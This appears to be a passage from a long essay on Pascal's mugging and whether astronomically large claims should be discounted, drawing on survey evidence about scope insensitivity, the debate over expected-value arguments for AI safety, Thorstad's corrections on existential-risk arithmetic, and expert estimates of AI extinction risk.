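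This reply is correct, but it helps only when there are that many rival hypotheses and the evidence doesn't favour any of them. If the future could contain 10 people, 100 people, or any other power of ten up to 10^24, there are only 24 hypotheses, and they could all have probabilities above 4%. The number of rivals matters more for the claim that one particular action will decide what happens. If a thousand charities each say that the future depends on them alone, at most one can be right, so their average chance of being right is at most 1 in 1,000. Reaching 1 in 10^24 this way would take 10^24 equally credible charities.

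Paying the mugger might save the 10^24 lives, but so might refusing him, or paying him only after standing on one leg for 43 seconds. Adding arbitrary details like these can produce more than 10^24 equally good rivals to his story. An argument based on telescope surveys or on the design of a particular machine has far fewer rivals, so the reply gives little reason to be so certain that such an argument is wrong.

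Dismissing infinite payoffs requires even greater confidence. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless theory must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. They imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. These people could spend nearly everything they have looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia, and keep looking as their hopes shrank. A discounter can avoid this by giving infinite payoffs a probability of exactly zero, as the Forum contributor recommends. But Beckstead and Thomas think it is hard to claim that our actions have exactly no effect on the chance of an infinite payoff.

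A probability of zero also stays at zero whatever the evidence, because multiplying it by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. One commenter imagines waking up in what seems to be the biblical heaven and living there for thousands of years. Someone who had started at zero would still have to be certain that the stay would end. Another commenter answered that such a person would more likely be insane or hallucinating. The contributor found the example persuasive, but wasn't sure that even a very long stay would be convincing evidence of an endless one. Both points justify a low probability, but not a probability of zero.

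The contributor also answers that a probability only describes how someone will choose, so giving infinity a probability of zero just means ignoring it in decisions. This avoids the charge of believing something without evidence, but it gives up the idea that larger claims are less likely to be true. Suppose a stranger offers to save 10^15 people. One woman values every life equally and gives his offer a 1-in-10^18 chance of being genuine. Another gives it a one-in-a-billion chance but never values any number of lives at more than a million. Both treat the offer as worth a thousandth of a life, so they will make the same choice about it, although the second thinks it a billion times more likely to be genuine. Their choices would differ only if the stranger proved that he could do it.

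## Whether indifference to numbers is disbelief

People may respond weakly to a large number because they doubt it or because they have stopped taking the number of lives into account. Surveys and experiments can help separate the two, because researchers choose the number people read and can ask whether they believe it.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes the best-known evidence, a survey about birds. Contingent valuation means asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Exxon funded the work because it expected the government to use such a survey to set damages for the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, when its tanker released about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. Exxon would have benefited if the method failed, but the researchers say the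 company didn't influence the design. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the method to pass.

In May and June 1991, 1,205 adults recruited at two Atlanta-area shopping malls completed a questionnaire about ducks, geese and cranes that were drowning in ponds of waste oil in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico. (Retellings often call them seabirds.) A proposed regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost through higher prices. Respondents wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. The questionnaires differed only in how many deaths the netting would prevent and what percentage of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl that number represented.

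| Deaths prevented each year | Usable answers | Median payment | Mean payment | Mean estimated by the main model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 288 | $25 | $80 | $59 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $25 | $78 | $59 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $25 | $88 | $71 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. An alternative model, which fitted the data less well, gave means of $81, $80 and $123, a marginally significant rise. The samples were too small to detect a $12 difference, but a proportional response would have been obvious. Given the standard errors in the main model, people were probably willing to pay less than twice as much for a hundred times as many birds.

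More recent experiments on donations have found the same pattern. Maier, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (Sequential) Unit Asking*, asked people what they would give to help one person before asking about a group, a technique meant to make people think about the group's size. Across four studies with 2,045 participants, the researchers found no evidence that people offered more for larger groups. Economists still argue about how general this indifference is. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, describes it as the central claim made by critics of such surveys.

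### What a doubter would have to believe

Suppose a questionnaire asks a woman how much she would pay for netting to save a stated number of birds. Suppose also that she values every bird equally, and that the netting will save either the stated number or none. If she would pay the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, she must think the larger number is a hundred times less likely to be right.

The table assumes that she would pay $80 to save 200,000 birds and would be 90% confident in a claim about 2,000.

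| Her confidence in the claim about 200,000 birds | What she should pay to save 2,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | $0.80 |
| 50% | $1.44 |
| 10% | $7.20 |
| 1% | $72 |

A limited budget doesn't explain the result either. It would stop her from paying $8,000 for the larger number, but not from paying 80 cents for the smaller one.

Confidence of about 1% is hard to defend here. The questionnaire said there were more than 250,000 ponds, so 200,000 deaths a year is less than one bird per pond. The smaller claim implies one death for every 125 ponds, which is arguably more surprising. The researchers got the idea for the survey from a newspaper article reporting that more birds had died in these ponds than in the Exxon Valdez spill. Estimates of bird deaths from the spill run as high as 250,000. If the article was right, the largest number in the survey may have been the closest to the truth, and anyone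 who cut it a hundredfold made a serious mistake.

The table also understates how skeptical the doubter must be to justify equal payments, because an exaggerated claim may still be partly true. She has to expect the netting to save only about 2,000 birds on average, even after reading that it would save 200,000.

A more moderate doubter might combine the questionnaire's number with her own guess. If she treats both as uncertain by some factor, as with the lognormal prior, the number she ends up believing is

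guess^(1 − w) × claim^w

where w is the weight she gives to the claim. Making the claim a hundred times larger multiplies her belief by 100^w. Equal weights would make it ten times larger. The main model's estimates rose by a factor of only 1.2, which requires a weight of about 0.04. She would have to trust her own guess about drowned ducks in Texas almost completely, and few shoppers in Georgia can have had much basis for one.

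The argument about leverage does not apply to these respondents, because each gave one answer in a survey about a federal regulation. Their position was just as ordinary with 200,000 birds at stake as with 2,000.

### What respondents said they believed

The questionnaire asked whether people agreed that covering the ponds would "not significantly affect the migratory waterfowl population". If disbelief explained the results, those who agreed should have offered less. Desvousges and colleagues estimated that, other things being equal, people who agreed offered $23 less in the version with 2,000 birds, $2 more with 20,000 and $17 more with 200,000. None of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero.

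This is a poor measure of doubt, though. Two thousand birds are about 0.02% of 8.5 million, so someone could be certain that the netting would work and still agree that it wouldn't affect the population much. That person might also have good reason to pay little attention to the number if they care about whether ducks thrive as a species and not about each duck, since even 200,000 deaths are only about 2% of the region's waterfowl.

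The researchers also removed some of the strongest doubters before comparing payments. They excluded people who offered nothing and said this was mainly because the netting wouldn't work, along with people who offered nothing in protest for several other reasons. These groups made up only 8% of the sample. If larger numbers had provoked much more disbelief, more people should have rejected the exercise when they read about 200,000 birds. But the researchers excluded a similar share of answers, counting all reasons, in each version. They excluded 28% with 2,000 birds and 30% in each of the other two.

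A companion survey about oil spills provides clearer evidence that people reject some large claims. During early testing, participants didn't believe that new response centres could prevent all the environmental damage from spills. The researchers therefore told participants that the centres would prevent 90% of the damage from spills under 50,000 gallons and 75% from larger ones.

They then asked one group to value local centres that dealt only with the smaller spills, and another to value the same centres plus regional ones for larger spills. The first group offered $144 on average and the second $95, with a median of $50 in both. Someone who thought the regional centres were useless should still have offered as much as the first group. Disbelief could explain a lower offer only if the promise of regional centres made people doubt the local ones too. When the researchers asked other people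 to accept or reject a fixed price, the two programmes got similar responses. Of the 64 people asked to pay $1,000 a year for the local centres alone, 19 agreed, which suggests that some were expressing support for clean coasts rather than considering what they would actually pay.

The best survey evidence for the defence comes from a study that asked people to value a scheme to protect all or part of a wetland. Researchers at first found mixed evidence that the size of the area mattered. Once they allowed for how realistic people considered each scheme, the effect of size was highly significant. So disbelief can hide a concern for quantity. But a significant effect may still be far from proportional to the area protected, and people who like a scheme may be more willing to call it realistic.

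### Paying a fair share

People can believe a number completely and still not use it to work out their answer. Schkade and Payne ran a parallel study with the waterfowl questionnaire, in which people thought aloud while deciding how much to pay. *How people respond to contingent valuation question* reports that respondents seemed to construct an amount on the spot from several considerations, including an obligation to pay a fair share of the cost and a wish to show concern for a wider set of environmental issues.

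The fair-share explanation fits the bird survey well. Every version described the same 250,000 ponds, which would cost the same to cover however many birds they killed. A respondent who tried to estimate her household's share of that cost should have given the same answer whichever of the three versions she read. Desvousges and colleagues noticed during testing that many people were estimating the cost of the programme instead of its value to them. They added a sentence to discourage this, but they didn't exclude people who later said their payment was an estimate of the cost.

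Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that another cause is the unrealistic demands these surveys make on people's thinking. Few people have ever had to decide what a duck is worth to them, and without a price per duck they can't multiply by the number of ducks. This explanation and the fair-share one are both more plausible than the idea that many people were confident the larger number was a hundred times too high.

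### Advertised savings

Shoppers are a better example for the defence, because they know stores have a motive to exaggerate. In *The Discounting of Discounts and Promotion Thresholds*, Gupta and Cooper (1992) found that people typically expected to save less than an advertisement claimed. The size of the advertised discount, the store's image and whether the product was a name brand all affected how much people marked down the claim. This is direct evidence that ordinary people adjust claims for both the source and the number.

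But shoppers don't discount larger claims so heavily that they expect no more from them than from smaller ones. Suppose a woman expects an advertised saving of 20% to be 18%, and one of 60% to be 40%. She believes nine-tenths of the first claim and only two-thirds of the second, but she still expects the second offer to save her more than twice as much. Krishna, Briesch, Lehmann and colleagues (2002) combined earlier experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Price Presentation on Perceived Savings* and found that larger discounts led people to perceive larger savings.

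Exaggeration can influence even people who doubt it. In *The Effect of Plausible and Exaggerated Reference Prices on Consumer Perceptions and Price Search*, Urbany, Bearden and Weilbaker (1988) tested advertisements that compared a sale price with a supposed regular price. An exaggerated regular price raised people's estimates of what the store normally charged and made the offer look better value, even among people who were sceptical of it. These sceptics didn't fully correct for the exaggeration, which is the opposite of the mistake the defence needs to explain.

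Gupta and Cooper found a saturation point, beyond which a larger discount hardly increased people's intention to buy. That resembles the flat responses in the bird survey, but it needn't come from disbelief. Someone who has already decided to buy a pair of shoes at half price can't become much more likely to buy them at 70% off.

### Certified numbers and side-by-side comparisons

If responses are flat because people doubt the number, they should scale once people have good reason to trust it. A direct test would give some respondents the claim about 2,000 or 200,000 birds as before, and give others the same claim backed by an independent count. If the defence is right, people in the second group should offer to pay much more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000.

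Evidence from cases where the number is hard to doubt goes against the defence. *Rational Actors or Rational Fools* (Slovic, Finucane, Peters and MacGregor, 2002) describes an experiment in which people rated their support for airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. The average rating was 10.4 among those who read that it would save 150 lives, and 13.6 among those who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives, which is 147. Doubting large claims would give people no reason to prefer saving 147 lives to saving 150. A more likely explanation is that 98% is obviously close to the maximum, whereas 150 lives is hard to judge without something to compare it with.

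Better evidence for a charity's work doesn't reliably increase donations either. In *The Effect of Effectiveness*, Karlan and Wood (2017) tested fundraising letters for the charity Freedom from Hunger. Adding scientific evidence of the programme's impact made no difference overall to whether people gave or how much. Recent donors who had given large amounts became more likely to give again, while those who had given small amounts gave less. The evidence may have removed doubts that were holding some of the larger donors back. The experiment didn't vary the number of people helped, so it can't show whether their donations would have risen with that number.

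A second test comes from *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, in which Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger. Nobody had much reason to doubt the number of entries, but it affected the price only when people could see that 10,000 was comparatively few.

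Disbelief doesn't by itself predict this reversal. A shopper who suspected that all such numbers were twice the true figure would halve both, and she would still think the larger dictionary had twice as many entries, whether she saw the two together or separately. Disbelief could explain the result only if she doubted the larger number more when she saw it alone than when she saw it beside the smaller one. A simpler explanation is that she didn't know whether 20,000 entries was a lot for a dictionary.

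Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird survey, writes in his foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues that respondents who see only one level of damage face a harder task than shoppers, who can usually compare the available options. He cites research by Foster and Mourato, who found that people responded more to quantity when they chose among several options than in an ordinary contingent valuation survey. Some of this difference may come from wanting to look consistent, since people may be embarrassed to offer the same amount for 2,000 birds and 200,000 when both appear on the same page.

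Presentation can also change how people respond to a number without changing how credible it is. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, asked people how much they would donate to save one panda or four. People offered nearly twice as much for four as for one when dots represented the pandas, but about the same for either number when they saw photographs. The photographs gave them no reason to doubt that there were four pandas, but may have led them to respond to their feelings about pandas in general.

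### The same response for different reasons

Disbelief probably explains only a small part of the insensitivity in the bird survey. Suppose respondents were 90% confident in the claim about 2,000 birds and only 50% confident in the claim about 200,000, an assumption that favours the disbelief explanation. Payments should then have risen about 56-fold, but they rose by a factor of 1.2. With equal confidence in both claims, a proportional response would have been a 100-fold rise. Payments fell short of that by a factor of 83, and disbelief on this scale accounts for a factor of only 1.8. Disbelief may explain much more when the source is dubious or the promised effect is hard to believe, as the wetland survey suggests.

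This doesn't show that people are wrong to respond weakly to a stranger who promises 10^24 lives. A person may be justified in giving such a claim no more attention than one about a thousand lives, even if she has never considered how likely it is to be true. But she is reasoning well only if her response depends on the evidence.

Defenders of the discount can't use ordinary people's indifference to astronomical claims as evidence that those people judge probability well. A careful discounter and someone who ignores all large numbers would both refuse the stranger, so a refusal is about equally likely under either explanation. Their responses should differ when the number is modest and easy to believe, and in those cases most people respond more like the person who ignores it.

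## What the discount removes from the case about AI

Arguments that AI puts an astronomical future at stake usually multiply four numbers: the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, the number of lives lost if it does, the fraction of the risk that a given action would remove, and one person's share in that action. A reason to doubt one of these numbers may not be a reason to doubt the others.

| Number | Example | Possible grounds for a discount |
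| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that AI causes extinction | 1% | Weak evidence, and past warnings that proved exaggerated |
| Lives lost | 8 billion living people and perhaps 10^24 future ones | Rough multiplication, and specific reasons to expect a smaller future |
| Part of the risk that the action removes | 1 part in 1,000 | Bayesian adjustment and the optimizer's curse, because nobody has measured it |
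| One person's share in the action | 1 part in 10,000 | The leverage penalty |

The chance that AI kills everyone doesn't depend on how many people might have lived afterwards. A listener may cut the estimate from 1% to 0.5% or 0.1% because the estimates in similar warnings have been too high, but she should make the same cut whether the speaker mentions 8 billion lives or 10^24.

Karnofsky's method is most useful for the third number. Someone who says that a research project will remove a thousandth of the risk is guessing, and no trial can check it. A power-law prior could cut such a guess to about a fourteenth of its size.

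### Eighty thousand lives

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive, and an action would remove one part in a thousand of that risk. The chance of extinction falls by 0.01 × 0.001 = 10^-5, so the expected number of lives saved is

10^-5 × 8 × 10^9 = 80,000

Greaves and MacAskill's figure for bednets was 0.025 lives saved per $100, or $4,000 per life. At that rate, saving 80,000 lives with bednets would cost $320 million. Anyone who accepts the estimates should therefore prefer the action to bednets if it costs less than $320 million, even if they give no weight to future people.

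Sharing the action among many people doesn't change this. If 10,000 donors split the cost equally, each saves eight lives in expectation and pays a ten-thousandth of the price, so the cost per life stays the same.

Adding 10^24 future people to the calculation means the action saves 10^19 future lives in expectation, over a hundred trillion times as many as the 80,000. With a number this large, it hardly matters whether the project is any good, because it would still save ten million lives in expectation if it were a trillion times less effective than its supporters believe.

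Stakes of 10^24 lives are about 10^14 times larger than stakes of 8 billion, so a proportional penalty makes them about 10^14 times less probable. The discounter can apply the penalty to the future lives alone or to the whole action.

| Calculation | Living people saved | Future lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No future people counted | 80,000 | 0 |
| 10^24 future people, no discount | 80,000 | 10^19 |
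| Penalty on the future lives only | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Penalty on the whole action | less than a billionth of a life | 80,000 |

Most discounters would presumably want the third row, but it is hard to justify. The action protects future people only by preventing extinction, which is also how it protects the living. If it has a 10^-5 chance of doing that and saves just 80,000 future lives in expectation, then the expected number of future people, if it succeeds, is only about 8 billion. Anyone who believes this must give a future of 10^24 people a chance below 1 in 100 trillion, even if humanity survives AI. They need the doomsday argument or some other evidence to support this belief about how long civilisation will last.

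In the fourth row, she instead doubts that the action could prevent extinction at all. Its chance of doing so falls to 8 × 10^-20, so it no longer helps the people alive today. It would be very strange if they became harder to save because more people might be born after them.

Yudkowsky's 226-bit calculation suggests that ordinary experience can overcome a penalty of this kind, although it assumes that the future will be large. Even a 0.1% chance that the penalty in the third row is wrong would raise the future lives saved from 80,000 to 10^16, so the penalty removes the astronomical term only for someone who is almost certain that the penalty is right.

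### The charge of Pascal's mugging

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews spent a weekend at Google with effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. When he questioned their focus on AI, they commonly replied that even a tiny chance of reducing the risk outweighs ending global poverty, because 10^52 future people might depend on it. Matthews objected in Vox that this reasoning could justify almost anything. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints with approval an extract in which he imagines a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless someone gives him $10 for a spell. Even a minute chance that the wizard is right seems to be worth 10^32 lives. Matthews called this a Pascal's mugging.

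Matthews was criticizing a passage in which Bostrom gave a future of 10^52 lives a 1% chance of being possible. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs give 10^30 lives, ten billion times what he claimed.) Matthews replied that such probabilities are made up. For all anyone knows, $1,000 given to MIRI might reduce the risk by 10^-17, which would save 10^35 lives, or by 10^-66, which would save practically none.

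Scott Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, answers that 10^-66 is not a believable probability that the donation will help. He describes a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when, at the last moment, a tornado picks him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. The researcher has also just won the lottery for the second time in a row, and a newspaper reports a tied election between two particular candidates. Alexander multiplies rough chances for these events and gets 10^-65. Anyone who uses 10^-66 is saying that the donation is ten times less likely to help than all of these events are to happen together.

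Alexander goes too far when he says that nothing is as unlikely as 10^-66, since any particular sequence of 220 coin tosses is about that unlikely. But he is right that Matthews had no such calculation behind his number. At $4,000 per life, $1,000 spent on bednets saves a quarter of a life. With 10^52 lives at stake, the same donation to MIRI saves more lives in expectation unless it reduces the risk by less than 2.5 × 10^-53, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure the reduction is that small.

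The same arithmetic also favours the wizard, whose spell does more expected good than $10 worth of bednets unless the probability that he is telling the truth is below 2.5 × 10^-55. If nobody may use probabilities that small, Matthews has to pay him. Matthews can refuse because the wizard's story, like the mugger's, has countless equally credible rivals. An argument about how AI systems work has far fewer such rivals, so the two cases differ in their evidence, which a rule against tiny probabilities leaves out.

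In its reply to Matthews that August, MIRI didn't defend the multiplication. It rejected arguments based on Pascal's mugging and said that effective altruists shouldn't donate to it "just in case". It based its case on the belief that AI will probably cause a catastrophe if nobody works to prevent one, and said it would turn to other problems if it thought the risk very unlikely. Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) adds that MIRI had disowned the mugging argument years earlier. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complains that people had begun to apply his term "Pascal's mugging" to any charitable appeal with high stakes, whatever the probability. He thinks Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and high stakes don't make a probability low.

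Matthews hadn't invented the argument he attacked, though. Karnofsky (2016) recalls that most of the MIRI supporters he met relied mainly on it. Both Matthews and Karnofsky had heard it often, although Alexander says the movement rarely uses it.

Part of the dispute came from confusing the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that one person prevents it. On a conference panel, Bostrom said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk, and Matthews took him to mean that the risk itself was speculative. When MIRI asked, Bostrom said he meant the chance that any one member of the audience would save the world, and compared working on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential campaign. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in 2013, arguing that each extra dollar given to a large all-or-nothing project raises its probability of success only slightly. He would call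 supporting such a project Pascal's wager only if the whole project had a tiny chance of success and its supporters used the payoff to end the discussion.

People already take precautions against small risks without regarding them as Pascal's muggings. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures, although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours and such failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. The action in the worked example lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, which is larger than the chance of such a crash. A defender of AI safety who accepts those estimates doesn't need a theory of tiny probabilities.

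Other critics make the better objection that the estimates themselves are poor. Nick Szabo, in *Beware Pascal's Scams*, notes that a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion seems to justify spending almost $1 million. But outside lotteries, he says, a low probability is nearly always a sign of poor evidence. Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, accepts that superintelligent machines could be dangerous, but considers many other risks more pressing and more probable. These objections apply to a claimed risk of 1% as much as to one of 10^-17, and to answer them MIRI has to show why it believes the risk is high, not just say that it does.

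### Thorstad's corrections

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the number of future lives instead. He argues that the usual calculations leave out facts about risk and population. He doesn't use a prior against large numbers, and he grants that every extra life counts and that people should do the most expected good. His working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), includes detailed figures.

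The mistake he discusses first concerns *cumulative risk*, the chance that humanity goes extinct at any time over a long period. Bostrom had imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10^16 lives, and calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by 10^-8 would save 10^8 of them. To save that many, the cut has to apply to the risk over all ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is

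(1 − r)^10,000,000

For this to reach even 10^-8, r can't be more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who worry about extinction put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. So a change that looks tiny may require distant centuries, which nobody alive can control, to be extraordinarily safe.

The next mistake is to ignore *background risk*, the danger from everything the action doesn't address. Suppose v people live in each century that humanity survives. The expected number of future lives is then

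v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With ten billion lives per century, this comes to 4 × 10^10 if r is 20%, about 10^12 if it is 1%, and about 10^13 if it is 0.1%. In the worked example, an action that cuts this century's risk by 10^-5 would then save 400,000, 10 million or 100 million future lives, where the undiscounted calculation gave 10^19. Thorstad points out that, oddly, the more dangerous people who want to raise the alarm say later centuries will be, the less value they can claim for surviving this one.

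He applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. The table shows the cost of saving a year of life when the biological risk is between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century.

| Assumption | 20% total risk per century | 1% total risk per century |
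| --- | --- | --- |
| Original estimate, ignoring background risk | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 |
| Spending cuts biological risk in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| Spending cuts biological risk in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad puts the cost of saving a year of life through global health work at about $100. The original estimate is much better than this, and both estimates for this century alone are much worse.

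The remaining mistake is to estimate future population from how many people a region could support. The number who will live there depends on how many children people have, and fertility is already below replacement in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe occurs. Under that projection, the action in the worked example would save at most 300,000 future lives.

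Thorstad also revises a model by Tarsney, which compares two ways of spending $1 million. One provides 10,000 years of healthy life now. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and then spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The second option is better if the later risk of extinction is below 1.34% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would need about a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next, five light years away. That would make expansion 20 times slower, and the risk would have to be below 0.145% per century for the second option to be better. At that speed, settlers would reach 1/8,000 as many stars in the same period, but the threshold falls only about ninefold because a lower risk gives them much longer to expand.

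*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calls Thorstad's objections thoughtful but disputes his conclusion. It starts from the argument he criticises, that a future of perhaps 10^52 people makes even a small cut in extinction risk enormously valuable.

A defender of that argument can point out that nobody knows the future level of risk. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it falls permanently to one in a million. With ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is

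0.99 × 4 × 10^10 + 0.01 × 10^16 ≈ 10^14

That is about 2,500 times the figure for a constant 20%. Using the average risk in the formula would hide this difference, just as using the average population misled MacAskill. Thorstad's correction for background risk therefore depends on rejecting the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. He recognises this and argues against the hypothesis elsewhere.

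Thorstad's corrections are weakest for the future that many people who work on AI hope for. A superintelligence that does what people want might reduce the other dangers and so end the time of perils. Falling birth rates needn't apply to digital minds, and he concedes that a digital population designed to value expansion is far more likely than humans to fill the space available. His figures are more persuasive for a future without such minds.

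### Counting only people now alive

In 2003, Bostrom was willing to accept a delay of millions of years for a little more safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive matter. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive is going to die and about 170,000 people die every day.

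He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it keeps their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If developing it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The benefit of 1,400 years in this calculation is itself a very large claim, so anyone who discounts claims by their size should be as suspicious of it as of a vast future. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Even with the full 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 44% if people valued each year 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper.

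Adding up years of life also ignores who gets them. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. Hardly anyone would agree to a plan that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, but it would then pass his test, because it averages 56 years per person (4% of 1,400).

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p be the risk of launching today, m the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), n the rate with it (1/1,400), and k the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

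(1/k) × ln[ p(m + k)/(m − n) ]

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105. The best delay is then about eight months for an initial risk of 20% and about nine years for one of 50%. For a risk of 5%, the formula gives a negative number, so it is best to launch at once. Waiting does a lot of harm in this model because about one person in 40 dies each year and misses the longer life.

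Bostrom says he has left the impersonal view, which includes future generations, for later work. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that judging the best timing overall requires considering other important factors. So the paper doesn't contradict his 2003 argument, though it shows how much that argument depended on people who don't yet exist.

### How many future people each conclusion needs

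Many conclusions about AI depend on counting some future people, but far fewer than 10^24. For example, suppose superintelligence would prevent all ordinary deaths, about 62 million a year, and delaying it by a year would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay would save 8 million living people in expectation, but 62 million would die during it, so it isn't worthwhile if only living people count. It becomes worthwhile if extinction would also prevent more than 54 billion future lives, because the delay would then save more than 54 million of those lives in expectation, which makes up the difference.

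The table gives the corresponding number for several conclusions, treating every life equally and pricing a life at $4,000.

| Conclusion | Future lives needed |
| --- | --- |
| The action in the worked example beats bednets at a cost of up to $320 million | none |
| Extinction is more than twice as bad as losing 99% of people and recovering | about 8 billion |
| A year's delay is worth a cut of 0.1 percentage points in extinction risk | 54 billion |
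| The action in the worked example beats bednets at a cost of $1 trillion | 25 trillion |
| Giving $1,000 to cut extinction risk by 10^-17 beats bednets | 2.5 × 10^16 |

Geruso and Spears's projection of 20 to 30 billion births is enough to support the first two conclusions. Ten billion people per century, with a 1% risk of extinction each century, would also justify the delay. The trillion-dollar project requires more than twice as many future lives as a 0.1% risk of extinction per century would allow. Matthews's $1,000 donation requires a future larger than Bostrom's billion years on Earth.

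Choosing between two projects to prevent extinction doesn't require an estimate of the future's size, so Yudkowsky suggests comparing how much each adds to the probability of a good outcome. But Matthews says some people at the conference called ending world poverty a "rounding error", and that claim does depend on the astronomical term, which a proportional discount would remove.

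## The evidence behind large claims about AI

The worked example assumed a 1% chance of extinction. If the chance is really 0.1%, the action saves 8,000 lives in expectation instead of 80,000. Nobody can measure this chance, so people who need a number usually ask experts, whose estimates range from about 0.1% to more than 50%.

### Surveys and panels

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. It asked them how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe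 disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. The median doubled while the mean hardly moved, probably because people like round numbers. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used in 2024, 51% of respondents said 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

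Nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer. If none of them would have said 10% or more, the share giving that answer falls from 51% to about 5%. That is the most extreme case, and the survey could also understate the share, since AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading companies. A bigger worry is that wording strongly affected answers elsewhere in the survey. The researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they said 2098. Since their answers differed by 56 years depending on the question, they may not have a firm opinion about extinction either.

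The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, gets lower estimates from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports median answers of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. In an earlier round, described in LEAP (2025), the panel had 277 experts. Fewer than half were computer scientists or worked in industry, and the rest were economists and think-tank researchers.

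The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. It included a concerned group of specialists and a sceptical group of mostly superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting near-term events. Together they looked for the events before 2030 that would most change their minds, but neither group changed its views much.

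| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power | none | 10% |
| LEAP experts | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| FRI's concerned group | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| FRI's sceptical group | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |

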